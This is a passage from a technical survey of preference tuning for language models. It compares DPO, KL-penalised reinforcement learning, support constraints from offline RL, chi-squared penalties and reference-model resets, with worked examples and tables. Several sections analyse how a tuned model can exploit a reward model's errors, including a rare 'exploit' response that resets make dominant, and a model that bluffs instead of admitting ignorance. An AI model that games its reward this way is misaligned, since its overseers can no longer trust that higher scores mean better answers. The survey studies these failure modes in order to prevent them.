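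The theorem gives the same limit as the odds formula. A model that matched the raters perfectly would have a loss of $-\log a$ on a pair labelled with the majority's choice, which is 0.357 when 70% agree. This is well above 0.049, so a perfect fit would leave the 30-nat error uncorrected. At β = 0.1, correcting it would require more than 95% of raters to agree.

Most preference datasets record one verdict for each pair, not the share of raters on each side. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows. Its optimum is an infinite margin, which would correct any wrong ranking. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and an accurate reward has a finite optimum, and below the threshold that optimum keeps the wrong ranking. A supervised error can therefore survive reinforcement learning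 because the penalty outweighs the reward, and survive DPO because training stops before the margin has moved far enough. DPO's gradient on a pair also shrinks as the margin rises, which slows the correction.

### How many rankings training corrects

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability, for a range of open models. Preference-tuned models generally scored below 60%. Two of the model families, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, allow a comparison of a supervised model with its DPO-tuned successor. These are their accuracies on three datasets of preference pairs:

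| Model | Anthropic helpfulness data | Stanford Human Preferences | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, supervised | 46.7% | 23.4% | 41.9% |
| Tulu 2 7B, after DPO | 46.1% | 23.4% | 42.1% |
| Zephyr 7B, supervised | 46.2% | 23.5% | 41.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 46.5% | 23.4% | 42.1% |

DPO changed almost nothing by this measure. The scores are below 50% because of length, but adjusting for length still left all four models below 55% on these datasets. By contrast, both families scored about 94% or more on a synthetic dataset after the adjustment, but their supervised models had already done so.

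The developers of these models may not have trained them on the pairs in the test, so low scores could partly reflect unfamiliar data. Chen and colleagues therefore did their own training. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on example responses and then applied DPO, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and three random seeds per model. They searched over four values of β from 0.01 to 10 for the two smaller models but used only 0.1 for Llama. They then followed a sample of 1,000 pairs from the training data.

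The loss fell steadily, but DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. In the Pythia run that the paper presents in detail, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point. Developers often stop training there, because the model starts to overfit if they continue. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only well after overfitting had begun.

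Some pairs even got worse. At the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, the pair about the privacy service had an average loss of 3.05 across the three seeds, up from 0.693 at the start. The model had moved further towards "You're welcome." Two other pairs with gaps above 400 nats also finished with a higher loss than they started with. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives only the loss that a correct ranking requires. Updates from other pairs may have outweighed the updates from these.

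These runs used one dataset, and its labels are noisy. A single rater labelled each pair and may have disagreed with most other people, so some of the rankings that DPO failed to reverse may not have needed reversing.

### The penalty or unfinished training

Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because a perfectly trained model would rank most pairs correctly. They applied their own formula to AlpacaFarm, where four raters judged each pair, to estimate the accuracy a model would reach at the exact optimum. Since they didn't know the β behind every model, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. With the adjustment for length, Zephyr after DPO scored 54%, compared with an ideal of 98% at the median of the five values. For Google's Gemma 7B, the figures were 54% and 73%, so training evidently stopped far from the optimum in both cases.

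The ideal figures are probably too high, though. The calculation treated the true odds as about 999 to 1 whenever all four raters agreed. But if 70% of people prefer a response, four random raters will all choose it 24% of the time. At β = 0.1, odds of 999 to 1 add 69 nats to the margin, while odds of 70 to 30 add only 8.5.

The ideal figures without the length adjustment are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Zephyr's supervised model ranked only about 42% of these pairs correctly, yet its lowest ideal figure is 90%, which should correspond to β = 10. At that setting, preference odds of 999 to 1 add just 0.69 nats, which would correct few rankings unless nearly all of the supervised model's errors were tiny.

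Yang and colleagues give a less optimistic estimate of the optimum. They measured the reference margins of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a widely used preference dataset and combined them with scores from a reward model. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning would still rank 45.5% of the pairs wrongly.

This estimate has the opposite problem, because the scores differed so little that the feedback moved the margin by an average of only 0.2 nats, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 47 nats. The 45.5% is therefore almost the same as the share of pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. If these scores are Bradley-Terry rewards, the average gap means that only 50.5% of judges prefer the better response, which is implausibly close to an even split.

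Even at a more realistic level of agreement, with 70% of judges agreeing on every pair, the optimum would still rank about 39% of pairs wrongly if the reference margins were normally distributed. So at β = 0.1 the penalty alone could preserve many wrong rankings between individual texts, although differences in length probably account for much of the spread in the margins.

Unfinished training affects reinforcement learning too. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), who also co-authored the paper by Chen and colleagues, calculated the win rate that different methods should achieve at their optimum. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the tuned model's responses to the original model's. In experiments with Pythia 2.8B, reinforcement learning fell well short of its predicted win rate. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge that decided the wins did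 not help. Across their reinforcement learning runs, the final training loss predicted the win rate better than β did. They conclude that successful optimisation mattered more than the choice of target.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of a dataset. They then trained the damaged model on the remaining pairs, comparing DPO with their own version of the loss, which requires a larger margin on responses to which the reference model assigns a low probability. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational ability.

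| Share of data used to damage the reference model | DPO | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

Both methods started from the same model and used the same remaining data, so the feedback contained enough information to repair more of the damage than DPO did. But the damaged model was both the starting point and the reference model, and the modified loss changes how the model trains on every pair. The experiment therefore can't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from the anchor.

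### Better rankings can accompany worse answers

If the reference model prevents preference tuning from correcting errors, weakening its influence should improve the tuned model. Chen and colleagues tested this by multiplying the reference margin in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A factor of 0 removes the reference model from the loss, 1 gives ordinary DPO, and 2 doubles its influence. They trained Pythia 2.8B at nine values of this factor and had GPT-4 compare each tuned model's responses with the reference model's on 500 training prompts.

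Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together among models whose parameters had stayed close to the starting point, but higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate among models that had moved further. The two measures moved in the same direction when the factor was 1.25 or more, which anchors the model more strongly than ordinary DPO does.

Chen and colleagues saw the same split within a single run of ordinary DPO. After a certain point, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on test data kept improving. They speculate that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. This supports the protective view, since the settings that corrected the most rankings did not produce the best answers.

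Zhang and Ranganath explain how the two measures can diverge. Ranking accuracy compares two recorded responses, but the model may rarely write either of them. Suppose a reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 10% and the rejected response 20%, and the other 70% goes to good responses that don't appear in the data. After training, the model gives the preferred response 5%, the rejected one 2% and nonsense 93%. The ranking is now correct and the DPO loss has fallen, but the model is almost useless.

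They also prove, more generally, that forms of win rate are the only evaluations that both score a response higher when judges are more likely to prefer it and weight each response by how often the model produces it. Ranking accuracy doesn't qualify because it ignores how often the model produces the responses.

This weakens, but does not remove, the evidence for entrenchment. Chen and colleagues don't themselves recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A low score shows that training left the order of many recorded pairs unchanged, but it doesn't show that users still see the behaviours raters disliked. To show that a supervised flaw survived, an experiment has to measure how often the tuned model produces it.

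### Reversals that the reference model did not cause

Some wrong rankings in a tuned model may come from the tuning itself rather than from the reference model. The odds formula assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately. A real language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so a change that makes one response more likely also affects others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this limitation can create a wrong ranking even when the reference model contains no error.

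DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, best explain the recorded comparisons. If no available policy implies the true rewards, the model is misspecified, and DPO gives the closest fit, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response probability 1/3. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and no value of θ raises both relative to C.

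Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 73% of them, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1. DPO fits this result by setting θ to 1/β. With β at 10, the probabilities become:

| Response | True reward | Reference model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| B | 3 | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| C | 1 | 33.3% | 33.2% |

The best response is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2.00 to 1.97, even though the labels were accurate, the data was unlimited and the optimisation was exact. Reinforcement learning with the true rewards would have moved θ the other way and made B more likely. DPO would have done the same if most comparisons had been between A and B.

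The example has one parameter and a language model has billions, so the example shows what can happen but not how often. The general analysis also assumes that β is large enough to keep the tuned model close to the reference model. Still, a wrong ranking after DPO does not prove that the penalty preserved a supervised flaw. The choice of which responses to compare could have caused it instead.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as a remedy that keeps the reference model. It adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each response in the training data, so the policy no longer has to account for every comparison by itself. Another loss term restricts the offsets to reward changes that would not alter the solution reinforcement learning reaches.

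They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before tuning. After training on a general preference dataset, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions and tested on held-out ones, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. Ordinary DPO can therefore correct many wrong answers while keeping its anchor, at least when the preference pairs closely match the task.

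## The view that training should limit which behaviours are allowed, not how often they occur

The bluffing model already admits ignorance a tenth of the time, so judges see plenty of admissions and the reward model can learn how judges rate them. A KL penalty still penalises the tuned model for admitting ignorance more often. Some researchers, most of them in offline reinforcement learning, think this is a mistake. They would rule out behaviours that the data barely cover and let the reward alone determine how often the model uses the rest.

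### Frequencies and permissions

A distribution constraint keeps the learned policy's frequencies close to the behaviour policy's. The KL penalty is one example. A support constraint uses the behaviour policy only to decide which actions are permitted. In a situation $s$, with behaviour policy $\pi_b$ and threshold ε, the permitted actions are

$$\{a : \pi_b(a \mid s) > \varepsilon\}$$

The learned policy may take any of these actions as often as the reward favours. The table compares the two constraints for a policy that always takes the same action.

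| How often the reference takes the action | KL cost of always taking it | Support threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 nats | allowed at no cost |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | forbidden |

With β at 0.1, the KL penalties equal 0.23 and 0.69 units of reward, so a high enough score can still lead the policy to choose the rare action. The support constraint rules out that action whatever its score.

For the bluffing model, a 1% threshold would let training replace every bluff with an admission, even if admissions scored only slightly higher. But it would give no protection if the reward model wrongly scored bluffs higher than admissions. If the error put bluffs ahead by 0.1, a KL penalty with β at 1 would let bluffing rise from 90% to 91%, while the support constraint would let it rise to 100%. The support view therefore relies on the reward being accurate wherever the data are plentiful.

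### From BEAR to an adjustable constraint

The idea took hold in 2019 with *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, which proposed a method called BEAR. BEAR searches for the best policy with the same support as the data, meaning the same set of possible actions. It approximates this constraint by using maximum mean discrepancy to compare small samples of actions from the learned policy and the behaviour policy, which produced the data. With few samples, the discrepancy is about the same if the behaviour policy is replaced by a uniform distribution over its support, so it depends little on how often the behaviour policy takes each action.

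Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that this was why BEAR worked. They rebuilt it in a common framework and found that its penalty weight kept rising throughout training. This implied that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint, and that BEAR was in effect applying a large ordinary penalty. KL divergence did about as well once they tuned its weight. They also briefly tried two measures designed for matching support and saw no clear benefit.

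The researchers suspected that the difference was hidden in their simulated robot tasks because noise in the data varied the situations more than the actions taken within one situation. They expected it to matter more in problems such as contextual bandits, where the learner sees a situation and takes a single action. Preference tuning has this form if the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action.

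*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu et al., 2022) introduced SPOT, a method meant to enforce the threshold more directly. SPOT trains a separate network to estimate how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action. Enforcing the threshold in every situation was impractical, so SPOT instead constrains the average log-probability, through a penalty of $-\lambda \log \pi_b(a \mid s)$.

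This relaxation gives up much of the original idea. Always taking an action with a probability of 10% still incurs a penalty of 2.3λ, the same as under a KL penalty of strength λ. The KL penalty also favours variety, but SPOT's doesn't, so the policy with the smallest SPOT penalty always takes the most common action.

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a small grid to show that a KL-style penalty can make a learned policy repeat the mistakes in its data. The agent has to follow a single zigzag path to the goal, moving right or down, and the episode ends if it leaves the path. The policy that generated the data chose the correct move less and less often as it approached the goal, and the policy learned with the penalty did the same. SPOT did well while the correct move was fairly common, but failed once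 the wrong move was much more common.

Their own method applies a fixed penalty to any action whose estimated probability is below a threshold, and no penalty to actions above it. Because the penalty jumps at the threshold, a small error in estimating an action's probability can make the method wrongly permit or forbid it. They therefore used a diffusion model, a more accurate kind of estimator than the one in SPOT.

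Across the medium-quality and mixed-quality versions of standard datasets for three robots, Gao and colleagues report an average score of 94.9, compared with 88.2 for SPOT, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. But in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) report an average of 95.0 on the same six datasets with an ordinary distribution penalty. They tuned the penalty's weight for each dataset and made other improvements to the algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Still, it gives little reason to credit the support constraint with the high scores.

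Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, treat the choice as a matter of degree. Their optimal policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_b(a \mid s)^{k}\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and α is a temperature. With $k = 1$ this is the KL formula. With $k = 0$ the behaviour policy's frequencies drop out and only its support matters. A value above 1 exaggerates the frequencies and moves the result towards imitation. For the bluffing model, with admissions worth one unit more and α at 1, the effect is large:

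| $k$ | Share of admissions after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 3% |

The developer chooses how common the learned policy's actions must be, on average, in the data. During training, the method raises $k$ when the actions are rarer than this and lowers it when they are more common.

### When demonstrators agree in some situations and not in others

Nearly every driver stops at a red light, but drivers merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them dangerous. A learner should copy the stopping closely but copy only the safe ways of merging. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, call such data heteroskedastic, meaning that its variability differs between situations. They argue that a single penalty weight can't suit both situations.

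A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose that a robot in a narrow hallway has data in which it moves forward 99.9% of the time and hits the wall 0.1% of the time, and that the learner wrongly values hitting the wall 1 higher. In a wide room, the data contain the correct move only 5% of the time, and the learner correctly values it 1 higher than the alternatives. The KL formula gives:

| β | Hits the wall in the hallway | Makes the correct move in the room |
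|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1% | 35% |
| 0.19 | 16% | 91% |

No value of β gives a good result in both places. A support threshold of 1% would forbid hitting the wall and allow the correct move. Preference tuning has a similar problem when it uses the same β for prompts that the supervised model answers reliably and for prompts where it gives its best answer less than half the time.

Singh and colleagues built a maze along these lines. In its hallways, the actions in the data always led toward the goal, while in its rooms they mostly led away from it. Two standard methods with distribution constraints failed to solve the maze at any setting tried. Strong constraints left the agent stuck in the rooms, and weak ones let it hit the hallway walls. The researchers' own method succeeded 80% of the time.

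They measure the unevenness with a quantity called differential concentrability:

$$C_{\text{diff}}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1, s_2}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}} - \sqrt{\frac{D(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $D(s)$ is the policy's divergence from the behaviour policy in situation $s$, $\mu(s)$ is how often $s$ occurs in the data, and the average runs over pairs of situations that the policy visits. If all situations are equally common in the data, a policy that departs from the data by the same amount everywhere scores zero, however large the departure. Singh and colleagues prove that when this quantity is large, a given level of safety requires a heavier penalty, which lowers the limit on how much the policy can improve. The limit holds even if the developer knows the best penalty weight.

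The ReDS method modifies an existing algorithm called conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that the learned policy chooses and raises them for actions in the data. It only lowers its estimates for actions absent from the data, so the policy learns to avoid them. But it also raises its estimates for bad actions that are common in the data.

ReDS trains an additional network to find those actions. This network imitates the data but weights each recorded action by $e^{-A/\tau}$, so bad actions get the most weight. Here $A$ is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that situation, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Half of the reduction now applies to actions sampled from this network, which offsets the increase for common bad actions. Good actions in the data keep more of their increase, and unseen actions still get a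 reduction. In a hallway where the data contain only one action, the constraint stays tight because there is nothing to reweight.

The team tested ReDS on a simulated four-legged robot in mazes and on robot arms that worked from camera images. In the "noisy" mazes, the data varied more in some regions than in others, and in the "biased" mazes, the preferred routes differed between regions. The scores are success rates in percent.

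| Task | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 45 |
| Picking and placing an object | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Sorting into bins, easy | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Sorting into bins, hard | 6.1 | 23.1 |

The noisy mazes were more uneven than the biased ones by the team's measure, and the hard sorting task was far more uneven than the easy one. ReDS's gains were larger where the data was more uneven. It also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games with data from policies that agreed in some situations and differed in others. However, BEAR and another method that the team classes as a support constraint scored zero in all four mazes, so aiming for a support constraint does not guarantee good results.

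On the standard benchmark, ReDS did about as well as existing methods. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's data, which come from policies whose behaviour varies by similar amounts in every situation. In the standard mazes, the divergence between a trained policy and the data had a standard deviation of 2 across situations, versus 9 and 18 in their own mazes. This could also explain why Wu, Tucker and Nachum saw no benefit from matching support. But Singh and colleagues made their datasets uneven on purpose and did not measure how uneven real driving or robot data are.

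### How the best penalty weight depends on the data

The same field has produced many direct tests of penalty strength. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced TD3+BC, whose policy maximises

$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is the recorded action, so the second term penalizes the squared distance from it. The weight λ is on the value, which means a larger λ weakens the constraint. Tarasov and colleagues built their method, ReBRAC, on this one, with a weight on the distance instead and a second penalty inside the value estimates. They then removed one component at a time and averaged the scores over three groups of tasks:

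| Version | Walking and running | Maze navigation | Robot hand | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| Without the penalty on the policy | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Without the penalty in the value estimates | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |

In experiments by Wu, Tucker and Nachum, the unpenalized algorithm they tested failed on three of four robots, so some constraint on the policy was needed. Pure imitation never beat the partially trained policy that generated the data. The best results came from methods between these two extremes.

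Performance depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. Tuning the weight in TD3+BC, with no other change, raised its average score from 52.2 to 58.3. For ReBRAC on the walking and running tasks, the expected score was 62.0 with one randomly chosen setting of the two penalties and 75.6 with the best of ten.

It seems natural that better data should call for a stronger penalty, because a good behaviour policy is worth staying close to. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists ReBRAC's best weights on the policy penalty for data from a random policy, a partially trained one and an expert:

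| Robot | Random data | Medium data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Hopper fits the expectation well, with the best weight rising a hundredfold. HalfCheetah fits it loosely, but Walker2d does best with the strongest penalty on medium data. Each entry is the best setting found in a coarse search that also varied the penalty in the value estimates, so a nearby setting may have done almost as well. Data quality is therefore a rough guide to the weight, and a developer may still have to test several values.

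An offline learner can't try out its policies, which makes them hard to test. Wu, Tucker and Nachum checked whether the learned value estimates could identify the best setting and found that they were not a good indicator of real performance. A developer who chose β by the reward model's score would have a similar problem, because the penalty is there to guard against errors in that score.

### A penalty that follows coverage

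Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, bring offline theory to language models by a different route. They keep a penalty on frequencies but make it much steeper for rare responses, using the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2$$

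If the tuned model always gives one response, and that response has reference probability $p$, the sum is $\frac{1}{2}(1/p - 1)$ and the KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$.

| Reference probability $p$ | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | about 500 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

The factor of $1/p$ corresponds to how little data there is on rare responses. If the reference model wrote both responses in each of $n$ preference pairs, a response with probability $p$ appears about $2np$ times. A response that is a hundred times rarer needs a hundred times as many pairs to appear the same number of times. Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence between a new policy and the reference model limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on the new policy's responses than on the reference model's.

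This penalty is closer to the pessimism of offline theory than the KL penalty is, but like the KL penalty it doesn't count comparisons.

The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $z + \log z$ and clips extreme differences between the two responses. The new $z$ term adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty, which the logarithm preserves. The KL penalty is needed because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, which breaks the derivation that lets DPO do without a reward model.

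The guarantee compares the result with any other policy $\pi^*$. With a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward is at most on the order of

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ limits the differences between rewards implied by the candidate policies, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For a policy that always gives one response, $C$ is $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of that response under the reference model. The tuned model can therefore perform about as well as any policy that the reference model covers well. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered candidate policy.

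The proof assumes that the responses came from the reference model, that the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the language model can represent the ideal solution. The best β also depends on $C$, which developers don't know. Huang and colleagues give a default that doesn't require knowing $C$, but its bound grows with $C$ instead of the square root of $C$.

The table shows how the steeper penalty changes the optimal policy when one response scores 1 higher than all the others and β is 0.05. It gives that response's share after training, with the χPO column calculated from χPO's combined penalty.

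| Reference probability | KL penalty | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 1.8% |
| One in a million | 99.8% | 0.0018% |

With β = 0.05, a reward can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{1/\beta}$, or 485 million, under the KL penalty, but by at most about $1/\beta$, or 20, under χPO. χPO therefore resembles a soft support constraint with a threshold near β. A response that starts well above 5% can end up with nearly all the probability, while one that starts far below 5% stays uncommon.

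χPO contains the one-in-a-million response at a setting where the KL penalty fails completely. This helps if the response is an exploit, but χPO would hold back a real improvement just as firmly. It would also raise a good habit that the supervised model shows once in a thousand responses to only 1.8% of responses.

Huang and colleagues also give an example in which KL does badly at every β. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have probability $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. One is worth 1 and the other 0, as are all the remaining responses. Neither rare response appears in the data about 14% of the time, and the fitted reward may then be higher for the worthless one.

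With 1,000 pairs and β at 0.032, the KL optimum gives the worthless rare response over 99.9% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.8% of the time. A larger β makes the KL optimum less likely to give that response but preserves more of the reference model's other worthless responses. Even at its best setting, the KL optimum gives worthless responses about 6% of the time.

### Whether DPO can learn responses the reference model almost never gives

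Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *P²-DPO*, which argues for a new way to train models that answer questions about images. They say it is "mathematically impossible" for DPO to teach a model a preferred response that the reference model would never generate, and that DPO's gradient, which determines the size of each update, vanishes for such a response.

The claim is correct for the KL optimum when the probability is exactly zero. But a language model normally computes its token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response has a positive probability too, however small. If a response has a probability of one in a trillion, always giving it results in a KL divergence of 27.6 nats, which is large but finite.

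The argument about vanishing gradients has a different problem. DPO multiplies the update for each pair by

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_l - g_w)\big)$$

Here $g_w$ is the logarithm of the tuned model's probability for the preferred response divided by the reference model's, and $g_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response.

Zhang and colleagues let the reference probability of $y_w$ approach zero while the tuned model's probability stays fixed. The factor vanishes in this case only because the tuned model already produces the response far more often than the reference model does. But training normally starts with both logarithms at zero and the factor at one half, however rare the preferred response is. At β = 0.1, the factor doesn't fall to 1% until the tuned model's margin has moved by 46 nats.

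DPO even has an advantage here over reinforcement learning, because a preference pair puts the rare response directly into the training data, while reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model happens to produce. The task is still difficult, though not impossible. In runs by Chen and colleagues, DPO corrected less than a tenth of the wrongly ranked pairs.

Zhang and colleagues avoid rare responses by having the reference model write both responses in each pair. For some pairs, it writes the preferred response after seeing an enlarged crop of the image and a more detailed prompt. They call the resulting data on-policy by definition, but under their definition a response must be reasonably likely given the original image and prompt. A response written with the crop and the more detailed prompt may not be.

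### Where to put the threshold for long text

A support threshold is easy to state for a robot with two possible moves, but it is harder to set for text because almost any particular long response is improbable. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a particular 200-token answer has a probability of $e^{-200}$. A 1% threshold on whole responses would forbid it along with nearly every other answer of that length, while allowing a few stock phrases such as "You're welcome." Lowering the threshold to $e^{-200}$ would allow long answers but also a lot of short nonsense.

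Applying the threshold to each token avoids this bias towards short responses but is a poor test of quality. With a 1% threshold, an answer would fail if a single token had a probability of 0.5%, even if that token were the correct date. A 200-token response in which every token had a probability of 2% would pass, though it would almost certainly be gibberish.

The bluffing example avoids these problems by treating all admissions of ignorance as one behaviour. Developers could estimate how common such a behaviour is by sampling responses and sorting them. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 samples, but a one-in-a-million behaviour would need about three million samples for the same chance.

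Which responses the constraint allows also depends on how behaviours are defined. If the supervised model often gives a date but rarely the correct one, a correct answer may be allowed when the behaviour is defined as "gives a date" and excluded when it is defined as "gives the correct date". A broad category can also contain an exploit. If a reward model overrates one stock phrase in admissions of ignorance, a constraint that allows all such admissions lets the tuned model use the phrase in every one.

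## The view that the reference model should be updated, corrected or dropped

A support constraint still uses a frozen model to determine which responses are allowed. Other researchers replace the reference model with newer versions of the tuned model, ignore it on pairs it ranks wrongly, or leave it out of the loss.

### Updating the reference model during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced Trust Region DPO, which changes the reference model while DPO runs. A soft update blends the two models' parameters after every training step:

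$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

Here θ stands for the tuned model's parameters, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the reference model moves toward the tuned model. A hard update replaces the reference model with a copy of the tuned model every τ steps.

The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a reference reset. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used resets in long training runs on reasoning, because the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the model's updates shrank. At each reset, the trainers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained and restarted the optimiser.

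Suppose that each round of training between resets reaches its exact optimum. The first round multiplies the supervised model's probabilities $\pi_0$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. The next round multiplies the result by the same factor, and so on:

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_i \propto \pi_0\, e^{ir/\beta}$$

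As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, this is also the optimum for a fixed reference model with penalty strength β/i. (Strictly, $i$ rounds need only $i-1$ resets.)

The table applies this to two earlier examples, with β at 0.2. In one, the reward model correctly scores admissions of ignorance 0.2 points higher than bluffs. In the other, it wrongly scores a one-in-a-million exploit 1 point higher than ordinary responses.

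| Rounds | Equivalent fixed β | Admissions of ignorance | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 23% | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 45% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.067 | 69% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 86% | 99.8% |

Resets gradually correct the bluffing, but they also remove the protection against the exploit.

Trainers can miss this movement because they measure divergence from the latest reference model. In the bluffing example, that divergence is at most 0.12 nats in each round, but after four rounds the tuned model is 1.58 nats from the supervised model.

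### Why not just lower β?

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the path to the optimum matters too, so reaching the same optimum isn't enough reason to prefer lowering β, even if it looks simpler. In their one-prompt problem, the starting model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. They train it with REINFORCE, the basic method underlying PPO, using exact gradients. The average reward rises steadily, but the best response becomes extremely rare before it recovers. Stricter targets for the final reward make this collapse exponentially worse and training exponentially longer.

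A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak for the final model to come close to the highest reward, and a weak penalty has little effect until the best response has almost disappeared.

With resets, each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the model near its current reference and makes the round easier to optimise. If each of $T$ rounds comes close enough to its optimum, Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the final average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

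$$\frac{\beta \log(2C)}{T}$$

Here $C$ is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best response. On most prompts, the model also keeps giving best responses at least half as often as it did at the start.

These proofs assume the reward is correct, so "best" means highest-scoring. If an exploit scores highest, resets can make training find it more reliably.

### What limits the total drift

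After the first reset, the objective no longer refers to the supervised model. The total drift then depends on β, the number of rounds and how far training gets in each.

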